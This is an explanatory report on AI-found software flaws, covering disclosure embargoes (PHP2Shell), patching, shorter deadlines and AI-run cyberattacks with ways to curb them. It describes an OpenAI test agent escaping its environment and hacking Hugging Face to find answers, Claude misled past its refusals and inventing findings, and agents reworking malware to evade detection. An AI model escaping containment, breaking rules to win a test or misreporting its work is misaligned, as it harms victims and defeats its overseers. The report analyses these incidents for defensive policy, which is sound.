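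A third complaint is that Anthropic itself keeps the record of flaws found and repaired. In June the security firm VulnCheck pointed out that the company's public ledger had listed the same 27 repaired flaws for nearly three weeks, and that it omitted the only flaw with a public number that Anthropic had named at the launch. Moussouris made a similar complaint in July. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* added that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the suspected flaws found by the model.

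Anthropic has since answered part of this. It has updated the dashboard several times, listed the missing flaw and publicly corrected its totals downward. For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Once the description is public, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the description hasn't changed. Outsiders can also check old totals against copies such as the one in Coopersmith's message to a public mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

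None of this lets outsiders test the suspected flaws that remain unreviewed. Anthropic also engaged the firms that do the reviewing. Their 94 per cent confirmation rate includes real flaws that somebody had already reported or that maintainers will not fix. The number of patches is a better measure, as Anthropic itself writes. Moussouris wants every new programme to record how quickly projects patched flaws before it started, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the programme helped.

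### The cost of patching in a hurry

As more flaws are found, owners also have more patches to install. By May, one release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, Microsoft expected its monthly batches to keep growing, and Oracle was repairing its products several times faster than before. Anthropic advised owners to spend less time testing patches before installing them.

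Waiting to patch has become more dangerous because attackers can use AI to turn a newly published flaw into an exploit within minutes. In March the security firm Mandiant found that patches were arriving an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But patches still need testing, because some of the hurried updates for Meltdown and Log4j had faults of their own.

The risk of breaking something grows with the number of patches. Suppose each patch has a 1 per cent chance of breaking something at a company. With 20 patches a month, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18 per cent. With 100 patches, it is 63 per cent. Better testing by the software maker would lower this risk for everyone, but a company that skips its own testing to save time would discover a fault only after it had caused a failure.

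So officials have begun advising owners to leave some flaws for later. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called in August for "ruthless prioritization", and CISA has told federal agencies to patch in order of risk. Moussouris doubts that a central body can set that order for everyone. By her count, at least two of the four criteria in CISA's directive depend on the organisation, so a hospital and a bank may correctly rank the same flaws differently. A small company with no security staff would probably still be better off with a general list than none.

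### Is this the Year 2000 problem again?

Three days after the Glasswing announcement, Dash (2026), in *Y2K 2.0*, compared the many flaws that AI was expected to find with the Year 2000 problem, because organisations everywhere would have to update their systems at once. This time, he wrote, they did not know which systems had the fault or when the deadline would be.

The first half of the comparison holds. In both cases, owners have to repair their own systems because no authority can do it for them, and they depend on one another's software. The uncertainty about which systems are affected is less new than Dash suggests, since most organisations in the 1990s had no complete list of their systems either. But their programmers knew what they were looking for, whereas AI finds many kinds of flaws, and a newly repaired program may contain another.

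The lack of a fixed deadline matters more. In the 1990s everyone worked towards a date that nobody could move, and the work ended soon after it. The nearest equivalent in 2026 was the public release of a model as capable as Mythos Preview, on 9 June. Anthropic, which built the model, chose that date, and in May it had said only that it hoped for a general release "in the near future". Owners who wanted to finish before the release therefore did not know how long they had.

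Delay is also riskier when attackers are involved. Many small businesses could safely wait for a date fault to appear and then fix it, but an owner who waits for an attacker to find a flaw may lose data that a repair can't recover. Because AI is getting better at writing patches, owners who start late may save money, as they did then, but they remain exposed while they wait.

The two cases also differ in who bears the cost of repair. In the 1990s a company that relied on a payroll system paid to have it fixed. Today a company may rely on a library that an unpaid volunteer maintains, and it loses little by leaving the repairs to the volunteer. Congress encouraged the earlier repairs partly by limiting what companies could lose in court. Moussouris, by contrast, proposes making commercial software makers liable for the flaws they ship, and giving maintainers public money and a share of the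 profits from closed products that use their work.

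## Can a flaw still be kept secret until a fix is ready?

Defenders can still keep a serious flaw secret for some weeks, but relying on secrecy for the 90 days that finders customarily allow has become risky. The fullest test so far is PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the web language PHP. Three teams working with AI reported the underlying fault within two weeks of one another in August 2026. The secret held for 70 days, until two days before the planned release. Maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle depend on this secrecy to write and test a fix before attackers start work.

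### A fault that waited two years

WordPress, Drupal and the software behind Wikipedia all run on PHP. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) say in *PHP2Shell* that 70 per cent of all websites use it. They work for Wiz, a cloud security company that was one of the finders.

PHP limits the memory each request may use. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a request that reached this limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-built data that PHP later treated as valid. An attacker could use this to run code on the server. If the server ran Apache with its PHP module, a stranger could do this under default settings, before any of the site's own code had run. The second flaw arose when a fatal error left PHP pointing at memory that had belonged to an earlier request. The Hacker News reports that both flaws scored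 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, while fixing something else that an outside audit had found. Nobody knew how to exploit it then. The security team worked out several repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a repair, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this a "structural failure", and the team has begun to decide by majority.

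Until 2026, the difficulty of the attack protected PHP's users more than secrecy did. An attacker had to chain several flaws and fit the exploit to each server's memory by trial and error. Tzadik and colleagues write that AI let them build working exploits and adapt them to several applications within hours.

### Seventy days of private work

The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On 11 August it reported an exploit that needed no login. OpenAI says Calif used its GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI's own staff reported the same underlying fault that day. The foundation dates the alarm to these reports, not to a scan of PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year. This suggests that a scan with one strong model can miss a serious flaw that another model later finds.

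| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the memory fault |
| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to attack it |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' official identification numbers begin to circulate online |
| 21 October, early | A distributor publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 13:40 UTC | PHP releases the patches, a day ahead of plan |

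From 11 August, fixing the flaw was the foundation's top security priority. Several people worked on it full time, eventually around the clock and through weekends. More people also learned of the flaw before the patch was released. Wiz thanks Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Akamai and others for preparing protections for customers who could not patch immediately, and distributors who package PHP for their users received the patch in advance.

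*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and its partners also told the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the cybersecurity agency CISA and officials abroad. According to the Washington Examiner, President Trump announced the force only on 4 October, so it probably had at most two and a half weeks' notice. That was late, but more than most officials had of Meltdown and Spectre.

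### How the secret came out

The flaws' identification numbers leaked first, on a Tuesday afternoon. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against several targets. It deleted the video, but copies spread and helped others develop exploits, according to the foundation's account in Greig (2026), *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The foundation saw several supposed exploits circulate that evening and found none that worked.

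PHP brought its release forward by a day, but could not publish immediately because people were still packaging the fix. Early on Wednesday the software firm Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance, released its own copies of PHP that included the fix. Attackers could then compare the fixed program with the old one while everyone else waited for PHP's release. The foundation accuses Chainguard of breaking the embargo unilaterally. Chainguard did not answer Greig's request for comment.

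Daniel Scherzer, who had joined the foundation in September, submitted the final changes at 6:30 a.m. on four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). Ondřej Surý, a volunteer, prepared installable packages, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). The patches came out nearly 23 hours after the numbers began to circulate.

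*How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) concludes that the process was in some ways a model but broke down at the critical moment. That is fair, though the breakdown shortened the ten-week plan by only two days. How much those two days mattered depends on whether attackers were already at work.

### Attempts, break-ins and servers left behind

Amazon says that PHP2Shell attacks began four days before the patches (Riley, 2026, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) also dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the patches came out. The two reports may rest on the same data. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several other security companies also saw attempts before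 the release.

The leak is enough to explain attempts on the evening of 20 October or the next morning, but not any on 17 October, when the flaws' numbers were not yet public. Whoever made those earlier attempts may have found the flaw independently, heard about it from someone inside the embargo, or been an insider testing an exploit or a filter. If criminals had found it independently, the embargo had already failed to protect the servers they targeted, and a shorter one would have been better. If insiders were testing, the attempts did no harm.

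Companies count an attempt whenever one of their sensors or filters receives a request that looks like the exploit. The sender may be a criminal, a researcher or somebody trying a script that does not work. Riley's figure of millions therefore measures interest in the flaws, not how many servers attackers entered. Many of those requests probably failed, since Wiz's researchers had to adjust their exploits to each target.

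Greig's report on the day of the release mentions exploitation attempts that Cloudflare saw, but no confirmed break-in. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. Popular AI (2026) pointed out the next day in *PHP2Shell* that this was a precaution, not evidence that anybody had hacked the sites.

The patches leave out many servers, because PHP no longer updates versions older than 8.2. An analysis by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, Greig reports. At least 758,000 of them, or 15 per cent, were on versions that no longer get updates, and only 85,000 ran the newest releases available before the emergency. Cisco's Talos team estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch. Both figures could be right, because the 15 per cent covers only servers that reveal their version and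 is probably a minimum. The number of addresses also doesn't match the number of websites, since one server can host thousands of sites and some sites use many servers.

### Emergency or overreaction?

By December the security industry was arguing about its reaction to PHP2Shell and other flaws found by AI. On 3 December, TechTarget's Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

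Sceptics can point out that the foundation found no working exploit among those that circulated before the release, and that there were fewer known break-ins than attempts. They can also fault some of the language. Wiz wrote that every affected website was at "immediate risk", but the attack that needed no help from the site's own code worked on Apache with the PHP module. On PHP-FPM, another common setup, an attacker had to find a way in through the site's software. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that OpenAI called the flaw "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory". Wiz sells security products and OpenAI sells the model that found the flaw, so both gained from the attention.

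The alarm was reasonable for a day or two, given what site owners knew on 20 October, although the claims about the whole web were too broad. Finders had shown that a stranger could take over WordPress, Drupal and Joomla sites without logging in, a video of the exploit was circulating, and there was no patch. Taking a website offline for a day does most organisations far less harm than losing control of it. As with the Year 2000 repairs, a quiet outcome cannot show whether the precautions were needed.

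The repair was less final than its announcement implied. Wiz had written that the patch fixed the problem "at its core" and removed every variant. But publicity had sent researchers back to the same code, and two days after the patches, somebody disclosed another flaw without waiting for the maintainers to fix it. The flaw was in the code that tracks file uploads, where Wiz had found one of its own bugs. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP was still preparing a fix on the morning of 19 November, so the flaw had been public without an official patch for almost four weeks. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP repaired seven critical flaws later that day, including one that came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

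### Why secrecy wears out faster

AI makes it more likely that an embargo will end as Heartbleed's did, because somebody outside it finds the same flaw. Suppose that each of *n* outsiders has the same independent chance *p* of finding it in any month. The chance that nobody has found it after *t* months is

(1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

| Outsiders searching | Chance that each finds it in a month | Still secret after one month | Still secret after three months |
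|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 21% |

Better models raise *p*, and cheaper ones raise *n*. Either change hurts a long embargo much more than a short one, because *t* is in the exponent. Insiders may also leak the flaw. In CERT/CC's example, 100 insiders keep a secret about 90 per cent of the time. If ten outsiders also search for three months, each with a 1 per cent chance per month of finding the flaw, the chance that it stays secret is 0.90 × 0.74, or 67 per cent.

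These values of *p* are illustrations, since nobody has measured it. Outsiders who run the same model on the same code also tend to succeed or fail together, so a flaw that no one has found yet is somewhat safer than the formula implies. But once somebody finds it with a model that anyone can buy, the discovery is evidence that *p* is high, and the finder should assume that others are close behind, as they were with PHP.

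The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every rediscovery as the end of the secret. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported what they found and attacked nobody. An embargo ends only when a finder attacks or publishes, so *p* should be the chance of finding the flaw and then doing either. For PHP2Shell, the documented failures of secrecy came from insiders, Calif and Chainguard. Outsiders may have played a part, but only if the attempts of 17 October were theirs.

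A published fix shortens the time further because it usually reveals how to attack the flaw, as Heartbleed's patch did, though the 2008 DNS repair was an exception. In July 2026, Searchlight Cyber (2026) disclosed a WordPress flaw it named wp2shell, which it had found with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in about ten hours, using about $25 worth of computing. The firm withheld the details for a weekend so that site owners could update, but two other teams, Calif and Hacktron, rebuilt the whole attack themselves in that time. Searchlight Cyber says public exploits were circulating within hours of the patch and attackers were using the flaw in less than two days.

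Withholding technical details after a patch therefore no longer protects owners for long, though it still prevents the least skilled attackers from copying a ready-made exploit on the first day. An embargo before the patch protects owners better, because attackers have no corrected version to study unless a distributor publishes one early.

### OpenAI's five stages

On the day of the PHP release OpenAI proposed a standard procedure for critical flaws in widely used software, based on what it and its partners had just done. Zorz describes five stages:

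1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, judge its effect, and build and test a fix. They also have AI models search for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that protect others get a head start. A distributor may adapt the fix for an older version, and a security company may write filters that block the attack.
3. Responders bring in governments.
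4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, hosting providers and operators.
5. After the release, responders publish guidance and keep helping owners to install the patch.

Whether an organisation is told early depends on whether it protects others, how much time it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations should get the same treatment, and maintainers have the final say. Each participant receives only what its job requires, which may be a few signs of attack to look for in network logs or a complete exploit. The group would reconsider its timetable if attackers used the flaw, the secret leaked, a public patch revealed the flaw, or a stalled repair left users at greater risk.

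These rules are clearly better than relying on personal contacts, as React2Shell's responders partly did. But PHP2Shell shows the limits of the three tests. Chainguard passed the first two, since it distributes software and needed time to prepare, but the foundation believes it failed the third, discretion, which a maintainer has no good way to test in advance. Calif found the flaw, so no rule about whom to tell would have prevented its mistake with the video. The first stage also fell short, because it produced an incomplete fix.

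The fourth stage also puts at risk the secrecy that the first three protect, because each new recipient might leak the details. OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". It has asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long embargoes should last and how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks.

OpenAI also asks whether a government or an operator should use a flaw to break into and patch a system that it owns or manages but has lost administrative access to. Its long-term idea is to scan the whole internet permanently and either warn a site's owner or patch the site directly. Patching strangers' sites would raise the legal problem that stopped the Conficker volunteers, which the first proposal avoids because the owner has given authority.

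### From 90 days to 30

Anthropic concluded that embargoes have to be shorter. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, applies to flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027.

| Situation | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| High or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
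| Maintainer does not reply, so Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic argues that the old deadlines assumed flaws were fixed at human speed and that two people would rarely find the same one. It says that neither assumption holds now and that it sees more rediscovery as models improve, though it gives no figures. The flood of duplicate reports to Linux's private security list also suggests that rediscovery is becoming more common. GNOME and Perl's security group had shortened their deadlines before Anthropic did, and Anthropic's 45-day limit for lesser flaws matches the rule that CERT/CC adopted in 2000.

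The new policy would have been hard to apply to PHP2Shell. A 30-day deadline from Calif's report would have fallen on 10 September, eight days before OpenAI reported further ways to attack and almost six weeks before the patches. Publishing then would have exposed most PHP sites with no patch to install. Anthropic promises to negotiate over flaws that cannot be fixed quickly, giving critical infrastructure and changes to technical standards as examples. PHP would arguably have qualified, but its maintainers would have had to ask to negotiate during the emergency.

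Most projects have less help than PHP did. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that PHP's own security work falls to "a small group of volunteers and PHP Foundation contractors". Between July and mid-October the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps group the reports, but a person decides on each one and works on every patch.

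A shorter deadline does not let such a team repair more flaws. If a project receives ten valid reports a month and can repair four, six flaws a month will eventually reach their deadline unrepaired, whether the limit is 30 days or 90. The shorter limit only makes them public earlier, which helps owners who can switch off the faulty part and hurts those who can't. A shorter deadline speeds up repairs when a maintainer could fix a flaw in a month but would otherwise leave it for three.

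Anthropic admits that the change may put more pressure on maintainers. It says it will send a patch or workaround with each report where it can, and agree on a sustainable pace before it sends many reports to one project. For an overloaded project, this promise matters more than the length of the deadline. But it also means Anthropic will hold some flaws before reporting them, with no deadline running, while other people's models can find them just as easily. The policy exempts findings that no person has reviewed, including those from Anthropic's free scanning service. This exemption may cover a large share of its reports, depending on how many its staff check.

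The first effects will come from old reports of serious flaws that have already passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication. The company is giving the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days before publishing the reports on its dashboard. Only some of the thousands of unpatched flaws in its backlog are both serious and overdue.

Owners who update slowly face a different problem because the deadlines govern when a patch appears, not when anyone installs it. Anthropic used to publish the details of a flaw 45 days after the patch and will now wait only 30, so a hospital that needs two months to test an update will have 15 fewer days before the details are public. The loss is smaller than that number suggests, since attackers can often work out an exploit from the patch within days. Neither waiting period helps the hundreds of thousands of addresses on abandoned versions of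 PHP unless a distributor adapts the fix or the owner moves to a newer version.

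## Who can stop an attack carried out by AI when no patch would end it?

The company that hosts the attacker's AI model can stop such an attack by closing the attacker's account, if it notices in time. It can do much less about an attacker who uses somebody else's account, and nothing about one who runs a model on their own computers. Patches and disclosure deadlines deal with one flaw at a time, but an AI agent, a program in which a model plans and carries out a task in many steps, can move on to stolen passwords, insecure settings or other newly published flaws.

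### The campaign that Anthropic found in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that relied on its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, closed the attackers' accounts as it found them, and informed victims and the authorities. It told the public in November.

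People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from studying a network to breaking into it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did the other 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, but the attackers claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results.

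The ten days cover only Anthropic's response. The company did not say when the attackers began, but it acknowledged that their deception had worked long enough for them to launch the campaign.

### The attacks of 2026

The best-documented attack of 2026 began in July during an OpenAI test of AI agents on cybersecurity problems, with no criminal behind it. One agent got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers, according to Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face later attributed more than 17,600 actions to two OpenAI agents, one of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

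Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, which was flagged by its security software that uses a language model to sort real warnings from daily noise. Staff closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and told the police, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). At that point they didn't know whose agent was responsible.

Rescana's *OpenAI Autonomous Agent Exploits Hugging Face Data Pipeline* dates the agent's first attempt to escape to 9 July, the break-in to 11 July and its containment to 13 July. OpenAI found supporting evidence in its own logs on 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had published its account. OpenAI disputes part of this. It told Reuters that the news agency's similar report contained "several inaccuracies", but did not name them. It also says its own security team noticed unusual activity, but does not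 say when.

Criminals and spies were also using agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, used one stolen credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

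| Attack | Who noticed | Response | Known timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic closed accounts and informed victims | ten days of bans after detection |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face rebuilt machines and replaced credentials | contained two days after the break-in |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2025–26 | Anthropic | Anthropic closed accounts and worked with victims and authorities | attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks |
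| A lone activist against European political groups, spring 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic disrupted the campaign | a month, entirely on stolen keys |
| Theft of thousands of credentials, reported September 2026 | Google's investigators | unclear | under six hours |

SiliconANGLE reported the credential theft in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. A ten-day investigation can expose an espionage campaign that lasts for weeks, but it is too slow to stop an attack that finishes in an afternoon.

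Several of these reports describe an attack as the first of its kind. Anthropic called the 2025 campaign the first documented attack that AI had largely carried out at scale without people. Pal (2026) writes in *AI agent reportedly carried out an entire ransomware attack on its own* that security researchers in July described an agent that had conducted a complete ransomware attack with little human help. Otto (2026) writes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google reported in November what it believes to be the first attack with no person involved at any stage. The victims were mostly French media, entertainment and education websites. Even in that attack, somebody had built the system and supplied the access it needed, so the claims differ mainly in how much people still had to do once an attack had begun.

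The system that Google found watches for new patches, works out what flaw each one fixes, and attacks machines that don't have the patch yet. Installing patches quickly therefore still protects owners against this attacker, but the system can start again with each new patch.

### What a model's host can do

A hosted AI model runs on its maker's computers or a cloud company's, and customers send it requests over the internet. The host can look for signs of an attack across all those requests, which no single victim can do. The host is therefore a control point, as the registries were for Conficker's domain names.

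Closing accounts is the simplest measure. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated checks and investigators found them. The figure doesn't show what share of the misuse Anthropic caught.

A host can also block dangerous requests, whoever sends them. Anthropic put stronger safeguards of this kind on Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, and found no cyberattacks that used either model in the period its September report covers. But the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. In 2025 Claude helped attackers who posed as defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face sent records of the break-in to commercial models for analysis, and the safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its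 own machines, and reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. It advises others to have such a model ready before an emergency. Hosts could also approve incident responders in advance, as Anthropic has begun to do with its tiers of access for security professionals.

Warnings between hosts matter because a banned attacker can go to a competitor. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies offer equally good models and each independently catches a given attacker 90 per cent of the time. All five would catch the attacker only 59 per cent of the time (0.9^5), so 41 per cent of attackers who tried every company would find one that missed them. If shared warnings raised each company's rate to 98 per cent, that share would fall to about 10 per cent. If one host caught nobody, every attacker could get through, however careful the other four were.

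### Stolen access and open weights

Many attackers avoid using their own accounts by stealing API keys, the credentials that let a company's software use a hosted model. The host then sees the requests as coming from a legitimate customer, who is billed for them. Anthropic describes a market in which brokers resell stolen keys, and one Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in four days, trying unsuccessfully to reach an unreleased Claude model. Shutting off a stolen key also interrupts the customer's service, so the host needs stronger evidence than it does to ban a criminal's own account.

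By October the security firm Symantec had found an agent designed to run a whole attack on hijacked access to models, Poireault (2026) reports in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. In another case the intruder set up AI services inside the victim's cloud account and asked for more computing hardware, according to SecurityBrief. Google says it disrupted several such campaigns by disabling accounts and other resources. Cloud companies can therefore cut off some attackers that model providers can't, since an attacker with their own model still needs computers to run it on. Neither group can cut off an attacker who has both a model and enough hardware.

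An attacker using an open-weight model doesn't need a host that could cut off access. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without an account and alter it to refuse less. Hugging Face didn't need Z.ai's permission to use GLM-5.2, and a criminal wouldn't need it either.

The strongest open-weight models trail the strongest hosted ones by some months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, had cyber skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same on its narrower cyber tasks, a gap of about four months. On another measure, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from November 2025, a gap of seven months. AISI says defenders can use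 this time to prepare. If the gap had stayed the same, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, would have appeared between August and November.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, arrived in August. In the company's own tests, it scored 84.5 per cent at finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and trailed only those two at building exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Its lead over Fable may be overstated, because Fable's safeguards are meant to stop that model from doing some of this work. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended, and its score on the exploit test more than doubled, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights and gave selected security partners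 access under controlled conditions.

That delay was the only control Z.ai could have. A developer of open-weight models can decide whether and when to publish a model but can't withdraw it afterwards, so it can only exercise control before any attack takes place.

Hosted models have also spread hacking skill. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to target about fifty organisations were undergraduates. The activist in the table worked alone and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign platform. Otto reports that Google counted 22 flaws in August that attackers had used before the software's makers knew of them, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The count does not show how many of the 22 were found with AI.

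### Who shares warnings with whom

AI companies cooperate mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that began work in 2023. In March 2025 all its member firms agreed to share information about threats, flaws in models (including ways around their safeguards) and worrying new abilities, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Participation is voluntary. The forum's director listed six members in testimony to Congress in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No Chinese developer belongs, so the agreement doesn't cover the company that made the strongest open-weight model.

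The companies have used the channel at least once, in April 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared ways of detecting distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, according to Armbruster's *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg. This suggests that close competitors can exchange sensitive information. It is weaker evidence that they would share as readily about attacks that mainly hurt others, such as a break-in at a hospital, because distillation costs the companies themselves money.

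In January 2025 CISA also published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them (CISA 2025). Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign and Hugging Face's account of July 2026 both describe contact with authorities, but neither mentions the playbook or the forum. Anthropic says it also passes intelligence to "industry partners, where appropriate", so the company decides each time whether to share.

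Other arrangements are still proposals. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Cyber Director's office to set up an AI information-sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that more than six months later, a CISA official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the technology industry's own sharing centre, IT-ISAC, argues that the existing centres should do this instead. They already have members and procedures, so they could at least have started sooner.

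On 27 August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter on cyber defence. It warned of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and urged leaders to make defence a priority and fix weaknesses in their own software. By then, AI models had escaped from tests and breached several organisations, according to *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026). Meta had reported something similar with its own models, according to *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (The Irish Times, 2026).

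The letter was an appeal, and governments had already gone further on some of its points. British ministers had sent business leaders a similar warning on 15 April (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). A week later, the UK government asked AI companies to help it build defences for the country's most critical networks. The Next Web's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence* points out that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act made much of what the letter requested compulsory from 11 September. A week after the letter, OpenAI and the Center for Internet Security (2026), an American non-profit, announced a pilot to help state and local governments use AI for defence. The pilot is a specific project with named partners, but it has yet to be run.

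### The order of 12 June 2026

The most forceful government action came before both the letter and the attack on Hugging Face. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It was an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence.

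Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a copy described in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The government later let selected partners back in and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to DW.

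Lawyers questioned whether export law reaches this far, because the government was controlling the use of a model that stayed on Anthropic's computers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of the law unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. The lack of review helps explain the order's speed, and may also explain why nobody seems to have asked first whether Anthropic could separate foreign users from American ones.

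The order shows that a government can act within days, before any known attack with the models it covered. It is much harder to show that the order prevented an attack. The attackers in Anthropic's September report used its weaker models, which the order left alone, and the company found only one case of misuse involving Fable or Mythos, an attempt at distillation. Anthropic was reporting on its own products, and its safeguards may explain why it found so little misuse of those two models. The order also could not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.2's weights four days after Lutnick's letter. GLM-5.2 was weaker than Fable, so the order still kept the more capable model from foreign users for a time, but it also kept it from defenders everywhere.

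### Labs or governments?

The labs have the best view of attackers who rent their models under false pretences, but victims and security firms have a better view of other attackers. Anthropic found the 2025 campaign by watching its own service, which supports the argument that the labs should lead because only they see an attack in time. But Anthropic admits that it sees only the use of Claude. Hugging Face spotted the July attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own test. Security researchers found the ransomware agent, and Google's analysts found the system that attacked French websites. That system ran partly on models that no outside company hosted.

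CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, considers information sharing between AI companies and government essential because Anthropic's private monitoring detected the 2025 campaign. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also wants clearer legal protection for companies that share information, but it describes exchanges with officials as voluntary and often informal. Under that arrangement, officials hear about an attack only if the company decides to tell them.

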